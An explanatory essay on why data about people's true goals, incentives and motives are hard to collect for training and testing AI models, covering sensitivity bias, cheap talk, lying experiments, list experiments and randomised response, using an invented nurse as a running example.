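# Why data on people's real goals and incentives are hard to collect, and what this means for training and testing AI models

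## What is a dataset of human goals, and why is it hard to build?

A dataset of human goals records what people are trying to achieve, their circumstances, and what they then did. AI developers want this data because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text, and most text records what people said or did but not why. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that an AI assistant may have access to an office worker's files and messages but no information about why that person is doing the task at hand.

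### Goals, incentives and motives

A goal is an outcome that a person is trying to bring about. An incentive is a feature of a person's situation, such as pay or approval, that rewards one action over another. Goals and incentives require different data because people in the same situation can have different goals. A researcher can look up a hospital's pay scale without interviewing its nurses, but payroll data do not show what each nurse wants.

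Writers on AI often confuse goals with incentives. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (Wang, Tang and He, 2025) lists survival, financial security, social belonging, emotional fulfilment and self-actualization among human "incentives". These are things people want, but someone who took the word "incentives" literally when collecting data would gather salary tables instead.

An invented example shows how the terms differ. A nurse writes in her employer's staff survey that she wants to care for patients. At the time she is looking for better pay, and a year later she wants shorter hours. Throughout, she also seeks recognition from the people around her, but she has never noticed how much.

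Her stated goal, the one she reports when asked, is caring for patients. That may well be true, but it leaves out what she is looking for just now. Her need for recognition is a motive, which is something that moves a person to act, whether or not the person is aware of it. Incentives are external. Hers include the higher wage at another hospital and the survey itself, since her employer will read the answer.

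Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices instead of asking about them. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. On the simplest definition, a person reveals that X is at least as good as Y if she picks X from options that included Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. If the nurse moves to a hospital that pays more, is closer to her home and has a better reputation, her choice shows how she ranks the two jobs but not why, and a dataset of goals is meant to record the reason.

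Choices can also mislead about how a person ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who turns down the last apple in the bowl when her only alternative is to take nothing, but who would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only her refusal might conclude that she preferred no fruit, when she was being polite. Even a preference that is read correctly may not be good for the person who has it. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions from "normative preferences", which represent that person's actual interests. For example, the nurse might take night shifts for the money and be worse off as a result.

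### What one record would hold

A useful record needs at least six fields. For the nurse in the first year they might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invented nurse | Where a collector could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Her age, training and post | Staff file |
| Time | The date of the survey | The survey form |
| Situation | Her pay and shifts, wages elsewhere, who will read her answer | Contracts, job advertisements, the terms of the survey |
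| Goal | Better pay (she wrote "care for patients") | Her own account, or a guess from the other fields |
| Action | She applies for a job at another hospital | Application records |
| Outcome | She gets the job, or does not | The new contract |

Documents can fill every row but one. Privacy law and cost may stand in the way, but the facts are on paper somewhere.

Molinaro and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, propose a fuller design for goals at work. Each entry records seven things: what outcome the person wants, who is responsible, who else has a stake, when, where, why and how. The "why" links a goal to the larger goal it serves, and the "how" links it to the steps beneath it, so the entries form a network. Each entry also records whether the goal is still active, how it has changed, and whether the person wrote it or a machine guessed it. Without that last item, someone reading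 the file couldn't tell a guess that the nurse wants more money from something she had said.

### Simulating, assisting and testing

Researchers can use such data to simulate people, with a language model standing in for them in a survey, an experiment or a market. Very large behavioural datasets already exist for this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which holds 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw and every response, along with details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers. The transcripts cover the person, situation and action very well, but users of the data mostly have to guess what a participant wanted from the session, such as the fee, an early finish or the experimenter's approval.

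Assistance depends more directly on goals, since a program that can identify what someone wants can help without lengthy instructions. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested whether models could infer a person's goal from video and audio recorded by smart glasses. They found no realistic dataset with accurate goals, so they wrote the goals themselves. In one of their 165 scripts, the wearer puts an object in the recycling bin and then faces a different kind of item. The assigned goal is to look up whether that item can be recycled. The team collected 3,477 recordings of 348 participants following these scripts. When choosing from four possible goals, people picked the right one 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to write the goal out, they produced a relevant one only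 55% of the time. The human score is good evidence that the scripts were clear, but it doesn't show whether any participant actually had the goal they were assigned.

Developers already collect less detailed preference data in bulk, for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs from a language model for the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each output a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high scores. Suppose the nurse asks for help with a job application and picks the draft that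 flatters her. The record holds her request, the two drafts and her choice, but not whether she wanted the job or the compliment. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the outputs people pick, whatever their reasons.

The remaining use is testing, in which a researcher compares a model's output with a reference answer, the recorded human answer that counts as correct. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares models' judgements of a whistleblower's motives with human ones. In one part, 201 people read about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, then explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on the version of the story, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small language model, gave such a motive in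 0 to 1% of its completions. The model judged the employee more kindly than people did, but this comparison can't show whether it was less accurate, because the employee is fictional and has no real motive to check the answers against.

Other tests rely even less on people's own accounts of their motives. *MotiveBench* (2025) has 600 questions about motives and behaviour, based on made-up character profiles, Amazon reviews and blog posts. Language models selected the reviews and posts that fit a standard hierarchy of needs, so buying a phone to keep in touch with family counts as a "social need". This is a sensible reading of the review, but nobody checked it with the customer.

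### Why the goal field is hard to fill

Wang and colleagues put the difficulty most directly. People may be unwilling to share their true incentives and personal goals. Their goals vary over time. Many do not really know what they want, because the motivation is subconscious. And motives are hard to put into the words that a language model would need. (They add that predicting the next word, which is how such models learn, would suit this material badly even if someone had collected it.)

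All of this sounds right, but the nurse is an invented example and isn't evidence for it. The paper makes the argument in only a few sentences, with no new data and one citation, to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's *Motivation and Personality*, a book from the 1950s. Its case study, a simulation of cryptocurrency trading, measures how much money the simulated trader makes, so it doesn't test whether real traders hide or misjudge their aims. The paper doesn't estimate how many people withhold their goals, how fast goals change, or how often people are wrong about their own goals. These are separate empirical questions, and each needs its own test.

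These difficulties need different remedies, so it matters which one does the most damage. A promise of anonymity might get the nurse to admit that she wants better pay, but it would not reveal her need for recognition, which she would leave out of even a private diary. Asking her again every few months would catch the switch from pay to hours, but would not make her franker with her employer. Wang and colleagues suggest adding diaries and first-person narratives to the training data. These could help when people struggle to put their goals into words, since a diarist has room to explain. But diarists also hide their goals, change them or do not know them.

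Molinaro and colleagues make an overlapping argument in November 2026 that draws on more of the psychological literature, though they too propose a design and report no new experiment. They describe human goals as constantly open to revision and partly latent, meaning unspoken, unclear or unknown even to the people who hold them. They also stress that goals are hierarchical, which Wang, Tang and He leave out. This would make goals hard to label even if people were perfectly frank and self-aware. On one evening, the nurse can correctly be described as filling in a form, applying for a job, trying to earn more and saving for a flat. Two careful people could label that evening with different goals without either making a mistake, and a program that compares their labels would count a disagreement. Goals can also conflict, as when overtime earns her money but takes up hours she will want back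 next year.

Inferring goals from behaviour also has a limit, because a goal concerns what someone wants to happen next, and documents, messages and past actions are evidence about what they have already done. A system could explain the nurse's job search perfectly and still miss that she is about to stop caring about pay. For these reasons, Molinaro and colleagues call true goal labels rare, citing the smart-glasses work, and treat even people's own reports as an imperfect standard.

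*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a simulation only has to be faithful to the patterns of behaviour that researchers observe. This is its answer to the objection that there is no single truth about human behaviour to capture. The standard is reasonable for actions, but it helps little with goals, which nobody observes. In the paper's own example, people sometimes act against their preferences to protect their reputation, or "face". A simulation could match every such action and still be wrong about what each person wanted.

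### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science, describes the faults in a record as problems of reliability or validity. A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it on something unchanged gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) applies both ideas to the labels people attach to training data, where reliability means that the labelling can be repeated and validity means that it is correct.

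*SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid. If the employer repeats the survey a month later, the nurse will probably write "care for patients" again. Her answer is therefore reliable, but it is not a valid record of what she is looking for.

The reverse case is easier to misread. Suppose she frankly tells an outside researcher that she wants better pay one year and shorter hours the next. Her retest agreement, the share of questions she answers the same way on a second occasion, is zero on this point, though both answers were true when she gave them. Low agreement over a long gap can come from careless measurement or real change, and researchers can't tell which from the two answers alone. A shorter gap leaves less time for real change, but she may just repeat the answer she remembers. Researchers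 can also vary the question. The nurse might say patients when asked what she values in her work, but pay when asked what would make her leave. That mismatch is a warning sign that repeating either question would not have revealed. All of these checks might miss her wish for recognition, since she would leave it out every time.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) ties reliability to random error, which scatters results in all directions, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them the same way each time. A bigger dataset reduces only the random error. If 400 of every 1,000 nurses mainly want better pay, but 300 of those 400 write down a nobler goal, a survey of 1,000 nurses would put the share who mainly want better pay at about 10%, with a random error of roughly one percentage point. Surveying 100,000 would cut the random error to a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still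 be about 10% when the true share is 40%. A model trained to reproduce those answers would learn the wrong figure, and a test based on them would mark the correct figure as wrong.

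## When do people hide their goals, and how far does this distort the data?

People usually hide a goal from someone in particular. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a question's sensitivity leads people to distort their answers only when four conditions all hold. They must have an audience in mind, think it could learn or guess their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences from giving a different one. The nurse filling in her employer's staff survey meets all four. She is thinking of her manager, suspects he could identify her, knows he would rather read about patients than about pay, and fears a worse rota. On this theory, she would state her real goal if any one of these conditions failed.

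Whether people hide their goals depends on who they think will read their answers, even if they are wrong. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries, held widely different beliefs about who was sponsoring it. A good record of a person's goal would therefore note who the person thought they were telling, but documents rarely show that.

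### Four reasons for withholding

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can affect what people say even when the listener has no power over them. Blair and colleagues note that 74% of respondents to the 1952 American National Election Study reported having voted, when official turnout was 63%. Faulty memory and non-voters who declined the survey may explain part of the gap, but many people are ashamed to admit that they skipped a civic duty.

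Fear of punishment is a stronger reason to hide one's goals. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants under social pressure. Political scientists often apply it to dictatorships, where citizens claim to support the regime more than they do. This misleads other citizens as well as pollsters. By some accounts that Blair and colleagues cite, East Germans learned how many others shared their hostility to the regime only when small protests broke out in Leipzig, shortly before the Berlin Wall fell. A survey of political goals a year earlier would probably have revealed little of that hostility.

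A person may also hide a goal to gain an advantage over the listener, without shame or fear. A house buyer, for example, doesn't tell the seller the most she would pay. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of what is now called cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can check. In the model, one person has information and reports on it to another, who then chooses an action. The two want somewhat different actions.

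Suppose a hospital asks each nurse how many extra hours of leave she needs next year. Needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 hours. The hospital wants to grant exactly what each nurse needs, but every nurse would like 10 hours more. If the hospital granted whatever the nurses reported, each would add 10 hours to her true need, so it can't rely on the exact numbers. The most it can learn is whether a nurse needs less or more than 30 hours. It then grants 15 hours to those who answer "less" and 65 to those who answer "more", which are the average needs of the two groups. A nurse who needs exactly 30 hours would like 40, which is halfway between the two grants, so she has no reason to prefer either answer. Every other nurse gets closer to the leave she wants by answering truthfully.

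The closer the two sides' interests are, the more information one side's answers give the other. If nurses wanted only 5 hours more than they needed, the hospital could tell three groups apart. If they wanted 25 hours more, their answers would carry no information, and the hospital would have to grant everyone 50 hours. The nurses in the first case tell no lies, but the hospital learns very little about any of them. People with something to bargain over may damage a dataset of goals in the same way, by giving true answers that are too vague to use.

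People may also hide a goal simply because they consider it private. The nurse may want a job near her sick mother and think this is none of a researcher's business, even though revealing it would embarrass nobody and do her no harm. Blair and colleagues point out that on taboo topics, answering at all may be sensitive, whatever the answer, and people then tend to skip the question.

### False answers and refusals

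Skipped questions can distort the data even when every answer given is true. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 nurses mainly want better pay. If 200 of those 400 leave the question blank and everyone else answers honestly, 200 of the 800 answers mention pay, which is 25% instead of 40%. Checking each answer for falsehoods would not reveal this distortion, because it comes from the missing answers.

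People who will admit something on a form may still refuse to talk about it. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the students surveyed admitted anonymously to cheating with AI-generated code, but only one of the 15 students offered an interview on the subject accepted. This was a small pilot, and some of the other 14 may have been busy. Still, low interview uptake makes it harder to collect data on goals, because it often takes a conversation to learn why someone did something. Making a question compulsory may not help either, if people who would have left it blank invent an answer.

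### How much people lie when lying pays

The cheap-talk model assumes that people will say whatever serves them best. For decades, economists made the same assumption about how people report private information, mostly without testing it. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies that tested it, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries.

In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. Nobody can prove that a particular report is false, but a fair die lands on each number about a sixth of the time, so researchers can compare a group's reports with that. To combine studies with different games and payments, Abeler and colleagues placed every report on a scale from −1 for the lowest-paying report to 1 for the highest. An honest group would average about 0, and a group that cared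 only about money would average 1.

The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar per point, honest reports would average $3.50, always claiming a six would earn $6.00, and this result would correspond to about $4.09. Higher stakes made almost no difference, though the maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50.

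The three-quarters figure is a share of the money, so it doesn't measure how many people lied. The average would be the same if 23% of participants always claimed the top number or if a larger group exaggerated a little. Some people clearly do exaggerate a little, because people who roll a six-sided die report too many fives as well as too many sixes.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people hold back from lying more. People exaggerated less when a computer made the draw, which let the researchers see the true result. When the chance of a winning draw rose from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim is less suspicious when most people win. Only two of the explanations the researchers considered fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest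 with a wish to be seen as honest.

### From dice to goals

Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which behaviour in these games correlated well with cheating outside the laboratory, so the results are probably not peculiar to dice games. If people choose false goals the way they chose false reports in the experiment with winning draws, they will tend to claim common, respectable goals, where lies are hardest to spot. For example, a nurse can safely claim "caring for patients" as a goal because so many nurses mean it.

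But people may lie more often about goals than about die rolls. Rolling a two isn't shameful, and reporting it makes a person look honest, so wanting to look good gives people a reason to tell the truth. A nurse who admits that she works for the money may look honest but greedy. A die roll is a definite fact that the participant has just seen. Goals are vaguer, and people usually have several, so the nurse can name her noblest one without feeling that she has lied. Abeler and colleagues also deliberately chose studies in which nobody bargains with the participant. Their results are good evidence against assuming that people lie whenever they would gain from it, but they don't give a rate of lying that could be applied to goals.

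### The size of the bias by topic

Surveys on sensitive subjects come somewhat closer. Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions on the same subjects. A list experiment asks people only how many items on a list apply to them, so nobody learns which ones. If 12% of people say they sold their vote when asked directly, and the list method gives an estimate of 20%, the bias in the direct answers is −8 percentage points.

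*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* later corrected eleven statements in the text of the results, including one that gave the estimate for prejudice about sexual orientation as +2 instead of −1. The original table of estimates was correct, and the figures below come from it, all in percentage points. The second-to-last column gives the range in which the true bias in a new setting would fall 95% of the time.

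| Topic | Error that researchers expected | Average bias | 95% interval for the average | Range for a new setting | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | −25 to +8 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | −12 to +26 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | −5 to +12 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | −12 to +9 | 12 |
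| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 | −8 to +6 | −22 to +20 | 16 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | −31 to +16 | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | −14 to +42 | 21 |

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find little evidence that people conceal their prejudices. Bias in people's answers is clearest when a truthful answer could get them into real trouble, such as admitting to selling a vote or opposing a dictator.

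A bias of a few percentage points can mean that many of the people with something to hide are hiding it. The bias from underreporting equals the share of people to whom the item applies multiplied by the share of them who deny it. If 20% of voters sold their vote and the survey estimate is 8 points too low, 40% of the sellers denied it.

Eric Kramon's survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election asked about something very close to a motive. Some people were asked whether a party or politician had given them money, and others whether they had voted for someone because of such money. The list method put the share who received money at about 20%, and direct questions gave a similar figure. It put the share who voted because of money at about 23%, but clearly fewer people admitted this when asked directly. Respondents seem to have been fairly open about receiving money but to have hidden its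 influence on their votes. This is only one survey, and the figures are rough. More people can't have voted because of the money than received any, so at least one of the two list estimates must be off.

All of these estimates are imprecise. A list experiment needs about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Blair and colleagues therefore claim only to rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics, and they could easily have missed smaller ones.

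The estimates also depend on people answering the list question truthfully, and they leave out anyone who refused to take part. List questions can't reveal what people hide from themselves. Researchers have no physical test for a person's goals, but where they can check answers against physical evidence, they sometimes find far more concealment. Blair and colleagues cite a review in which 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it.

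Some individual studies of authoritarian regimes have produced estimates of bias much larger than the averages. Estimates in the review range from −45 points (Weghorst 2015), on a question where researchers expected people to hold back, to +43 points (Kalinin 2015), on one where they expected people to exaggerate their support. Chance has probably inflated these two figures, since they are the most extreme of 34 noisy estimates, but true biases of around 40 points are possible in some places.

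Biases of that size could reverse a conclusion. The Levada Center, a Russian polling agency, put support for Vladimir Putin at 89%. If that poll had the average bias of 14 points, real support would be 75%, still a large majority. With a bias of 43 points, it would be 46%, less than half. Neither correction comes from a study of that poll, and researchers would need evidence about what its respondents feared to choose between them.

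### Talking to a machine

People interviewed by an AI don't have to worry about what a human interviewer thinks of them, but they may still worry about who will read the transcript. They will probably be franker with an AI about things that would embarrass them face to face, but not about things that an employer or a government could use against them.

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns how comfortable people feel. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents reported being at least as comfortable discussing topics such as personal finances, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human one. Fast Company Middle East reports similar results from a study of chatbot interviews by Jaravel and colleagues, in which about 15% of participants would have preferred a human. However, people can feel comfortable in an interview and still not disclose their plans.

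In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of the 15 interviewees felt more comfortable or more willing to open up because they did not feel observed or judged. But with no human listener to satisfy, some people also made less effort and gave shallower answers. *MimiTalk* (2025) found a similar trade-off when it compared AI-led and human-led interviews. Participants were franker with the AI about sensitive matters such as academic integrity, but they gave human interviewers richer examples, including specific bad experiences. Shallow answers make a dataset of goals less useful, because even a frank one-line answer may leave out the reason behind a goal. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of the field, still suggests using AI interviewers for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may want to impress a human.

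In an experiment on health, by contrast, people said they would be less willing to disclose information to a chatbot than to a doctor. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with being asked whether they saw or heard things that others don't. The script was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing through a computer, or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the typing doctor and 3.85 for the chatbot.

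Alsaad and colleagues' figures show that participants were significantly less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor in the room, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. Participants were also significantly less willing to disclose to a doctor who typed, and the gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor could easily be due to chance. Communicating through a screen may have mattered more than talking to a machine. Many participants also seem to have taken the typing doctor for a machine, since they rated that idea 5.12 out of 7 on average. All of them were predicting what they would do in an imaginary consultation, so the study did not measure actual disclosure.

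A chatbot may reduce social desirability bias without making the data more informative. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports less of this bias with a chatbot than with standard tests, but the personality scores that the AI inferred were not significantly related to people's education or job level.

### Who owns the answers later

Someone deciding whether to confide in a machine also has to guess who will hold the conversation in a few years, and that can change quickly. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began selling its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

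*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that the assets in the planned sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had treated the characters as friends, therapists and physicians, and had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with them. The sale also covered users' profiles and IP addresses. Yet the privacy policy had included the line "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the proposed terms would leave the buyer free to ignore requests to delete data.

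The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. It says the chats will move with the service so that users keep access to them, and that no under-18 accounts or data will transfer. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

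Even by the company's own account, adults' conversations are passing to a firm that was created on 13 November. This gives people a sound reason to be cautious with any company that records their goals, however careful that company is today. It doesn't show that they will now confide less in chatbots, which would need a separate study.

### Which goals, from whom and by how much

None of these studies measured how often people hide their goals, so any figure has to be extrapolated from findings on attitudes, past actions and dice rolls. When an outside researcher who can't identify the nurse asks about pay, she has little reason to hide that she wants more, and a bias of less than 10 percentage points seems a fair guess. She has strong reason to hide it from her employer. The closest comparisons for that case are studies of vote buying and of politics under authoritarian rule, which found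 average biases of 8 to 14 points and much larger ones in some settings. If 40% of nurses mainly want better pay, a bias of 14 points means that about a third of those nurses conceal it.

Goals that lose their value once the other side knows them are a harder case. A nurse who plans to resign unless she gets a raise will probably tell a friend but not the hospital. If the hospital surveyed her, she would leave the question blank or answer vaguely. List experiments don't measure how much information is lost this way.

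Goals that are both rare and shameful are the easiest to miss entirely. Suppose 10% of employees who report wrongdoing want to hurt their colleagues. Roughly the same share of Wu and Shi's participants saw such a motive in their fictional whistleblower. If concealment lowered the measured share by only 4 percentage points, the data would miss two in five of these employees.

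## Can people be given safety or a reason to answer truthfully?

Researchers can try to overcome people's reasons for hiding their goals by making it impossible to be sure of any one person's answer, or by paying people in a way that makes the truth their best choice. Both approaches are well supported in theory but have had mixed results with real respondents, and neither can reveal a goal that the person doesn't know they have.

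### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way of asking a sensitive question so that only the respondent knows what her answer means. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many nurses are trying to leave their hospital. Each nurse spins a pointer in private. With probability p it lands on "I am trying to leave", and otherwise on "I am not trying to leave". She says only whether the statement is true of her. A "yes" could come from a nurse who is trying to leave or from one who isn't, so her manager can't be sure which she is.

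The researcher can still work out the share for the whole group. Call the true share π. Nurses who are trying to leave say yes if they get "I am trying to leave", which adds pπ to the share of yes answers. The others say yes if they get "I am not trying to leave", which adds (1 − p)(1 − π). Therefore

share answering yes = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π

and rearranging gives Warner's estimate:

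π = (share answering yes − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If p were exactly one half, leavers and stayers would say yes equally often and the answers would carry no information.

If 20% of 1,000 nurses are trying to leave and p is 0.7, on average 140 leavers and 240 stayers say yes. That is 38% of the nurses, and the estimated share of leavers is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%. This estimate has a larger random error than one from honest answers to a direct question. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2015) gives its variance as φ(1 − φ) / (n(2p − 1)²), where φ is the share answering yes and n is the number of people. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 3.8 percentage points in this example. With honest answers to a direct question it would be 1.3 points, and randomised response would need about 9,200 nurses to match that. With only 1,000, randomised response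 is more accurate than the direct question only if concealment would lower the direct figure by more than about 3.7 points.

A researcher can reduce the noise by giving people less protection. At p = 0.9 the standard error falls to 1.7 points, but 69% of the nurses who say yes would be trying to leave, compared with 37% at p = 0.7. With that little protection, a nervous nurse might reasonably refuse to take part.

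### Tests against real behaviour

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, checked the method against the result of Mississippi's 2011 vote on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. The researchers telephoned people in 19 counties who had voted, according to official records. In those counties 65.3% of voters had rejected the amendment, but when asked directly, only 40% of the respondents who named their vote said they had voted against it.

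Before asking the direct question, the researchers had asked 943 of these people to toss a coin in private and say yes if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes. Heads accounts for 50 points of that. The other 18.5 points come from the half who tossed tails, and they make up about 37% of that half. This implies that about 37% of people had voted yes and 63% no, which is very close to the official result. The coin also made people more willing to answer, with 13% giving no usable reply compared with 19% for the direct question.

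These counties make the method look more useful than it would usually be. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where more people had voted against the amendment than support for the Republican candidate for governor would suggest, because they expected many voters there to conceal how they had voted. Some respondents also seem not to have followed the instructions. When asked how an earlier practice toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads. If the extra heads came from people who said "heads" without tossing, the estimate of the "no" vote drops to 55%, which is still much better than 40%.

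An accurate total can also hide errors that cancel out. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, looked for such errors by asking people about something the researchers could check. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered each a $2 bonus for reporting a lucky roll of a die. In one version, the computer recorded the roll, so the researchers could identify individual cheats. In the other, players won by claiming to have predicted the roll, and the researchers estimated the number of cheats from the odds. They then asked the players whether they had reported honestly.

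None of the indirect methods did better than asking directly. The coin-toss type of question used in Mississippi didn't reduce misreporting. A variant called the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question match, reduced false denials. But it also misclassified people who had not cheated as cheats.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Anyone who answers at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. Suppose only 2% of the nurses are trying to leave and a tenth of all nurses answer at random. Warner's formula would then give about 7%, and a researcher who expected concealment might take the higher figure as a sign that the method had worked. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, defend the crosswise model against the charge that random answers explain its results.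 But the danger is greatest for rare and shameful goals, such as wanting to hurt a colleague, because a few careless people can outnumber those who have the goal.

The Mississippi voters spoke to a live interviewer, while the Mechanical Turk workers filled in an anonymous online form. This may explain part of the difference, since a coin flip adds little protection when no interviewer hears the answer. Randomised response therefore seems worth trying when people fear a particular listener and have the method explained patiently, but hard to justify in an ordinary online survey.

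### List experiments

A list experiment takes less effort, since people only say how many items on a list apply to them. The researcher randomly splits them into two groups and shows both the same harmless items, but adds the sensitive item to one group's list. If people answer truthfully, and the extra item doesn't change how they answer about the others, the difference between the two groups' average counts is the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

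In Mississippi the short list had four items, such as having discussed politics with family or friends, and the average count was 1.54. The group whose list also included voting for the amendment averaged 2.11. The difference gives an estimated "yes" vote of 56% and a "no" vote of 44%, about 21 points below the official "no" share. The 95% confidence interval for the "no" vote was very wide, from 31% to 57%, but still missed the official figure. A statistical check suggested that respondents had broken the method's assumptions, though Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't tell why.

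The count reveals the sensitive answer of anyone to whom all or none of the items apply. Results can also mislead when different groups hide opposite things. Nurses on one ward might be ashamed of working for money, while agency nurses might be embarrassed to admit that they care deeply about patients. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated cases like this. The opposite biases partly cancelled out, so the measured bias was too close to zero, and a common diagnostic test wrongly indicated that the experiment had failed. They suggest working out beforehand which groups might hide which answer, and analysing them separately.

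List experiments need large samples because the harmless items add variation of their own. Each average also rests on only half the people, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. Blair and colleagues give the variance for N people in two equal groups as

(π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1)

where V is the variance of the count of harmless items and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive item. Suppose 20% of 1,000 nurses are trying to leave, V is 0.9, about what the Mississippi control group showed, and C is zero. The standard error is then 6.1 points, and it would take more than 23,000 nurses to match 1,000 honest direct answers.

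### Protected answers as AI data

Randomised response produces a noisy label for each person. In the example with p = 0.7, there is a 37% chance that a nurse who says yes is trying to leave, and a 10% chance that a nurse who says no is. Developers can still train a model on these labels because they know how much noise the pointer adds. The model can learn to predict how likely each nurse is to say yes, and Warner's formula then converts that prediction into the chance that she is trying to leave.

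These labels are poor reference answers for testing predictions about individual nurses. A model that correctly classified every nurse as staying or trying to leave would match only 70% of the recorded answers, while one that predicted "staying" for everyone would match 62%. Someone who didn't know about the pointer would conclude from these scores that the first model was mediocre and the second nearly as good.

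A list experiment gives no individual labels, but researchers can use the group average to test a model's population estimates. If a simulation of nurses estimates that 5% are leavers and a list experiment estimates 20%, the simulation is probably wrong. With 1,000 people, though, only a gap of about 12 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

With either method, the researcher has to think of the goal beforehand and phrase it as a yes-or-no statement. A nurse who wants to leave because her sister is moving abroad can't report that reason unless the researcher has included it. The methods are therefore better for counting known goals than for building the open-ended records that developers want. Even for counting, researchers have rarely used randomised response. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few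 applications in the half-century after Warner's paper.

### Paying for the truth

Economists have tried to give people a financial reason to answer truthfully. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure for finding out what something is worth to a person. Suppose a hospital wants to know the lowest extra payment for which a nurse would work a night shift. She names a figure, and then the hospital draws a payment at random. If the draw is at least as high as her figure, she works the shift for the amount drawn. Otherwise she doesn't work it.

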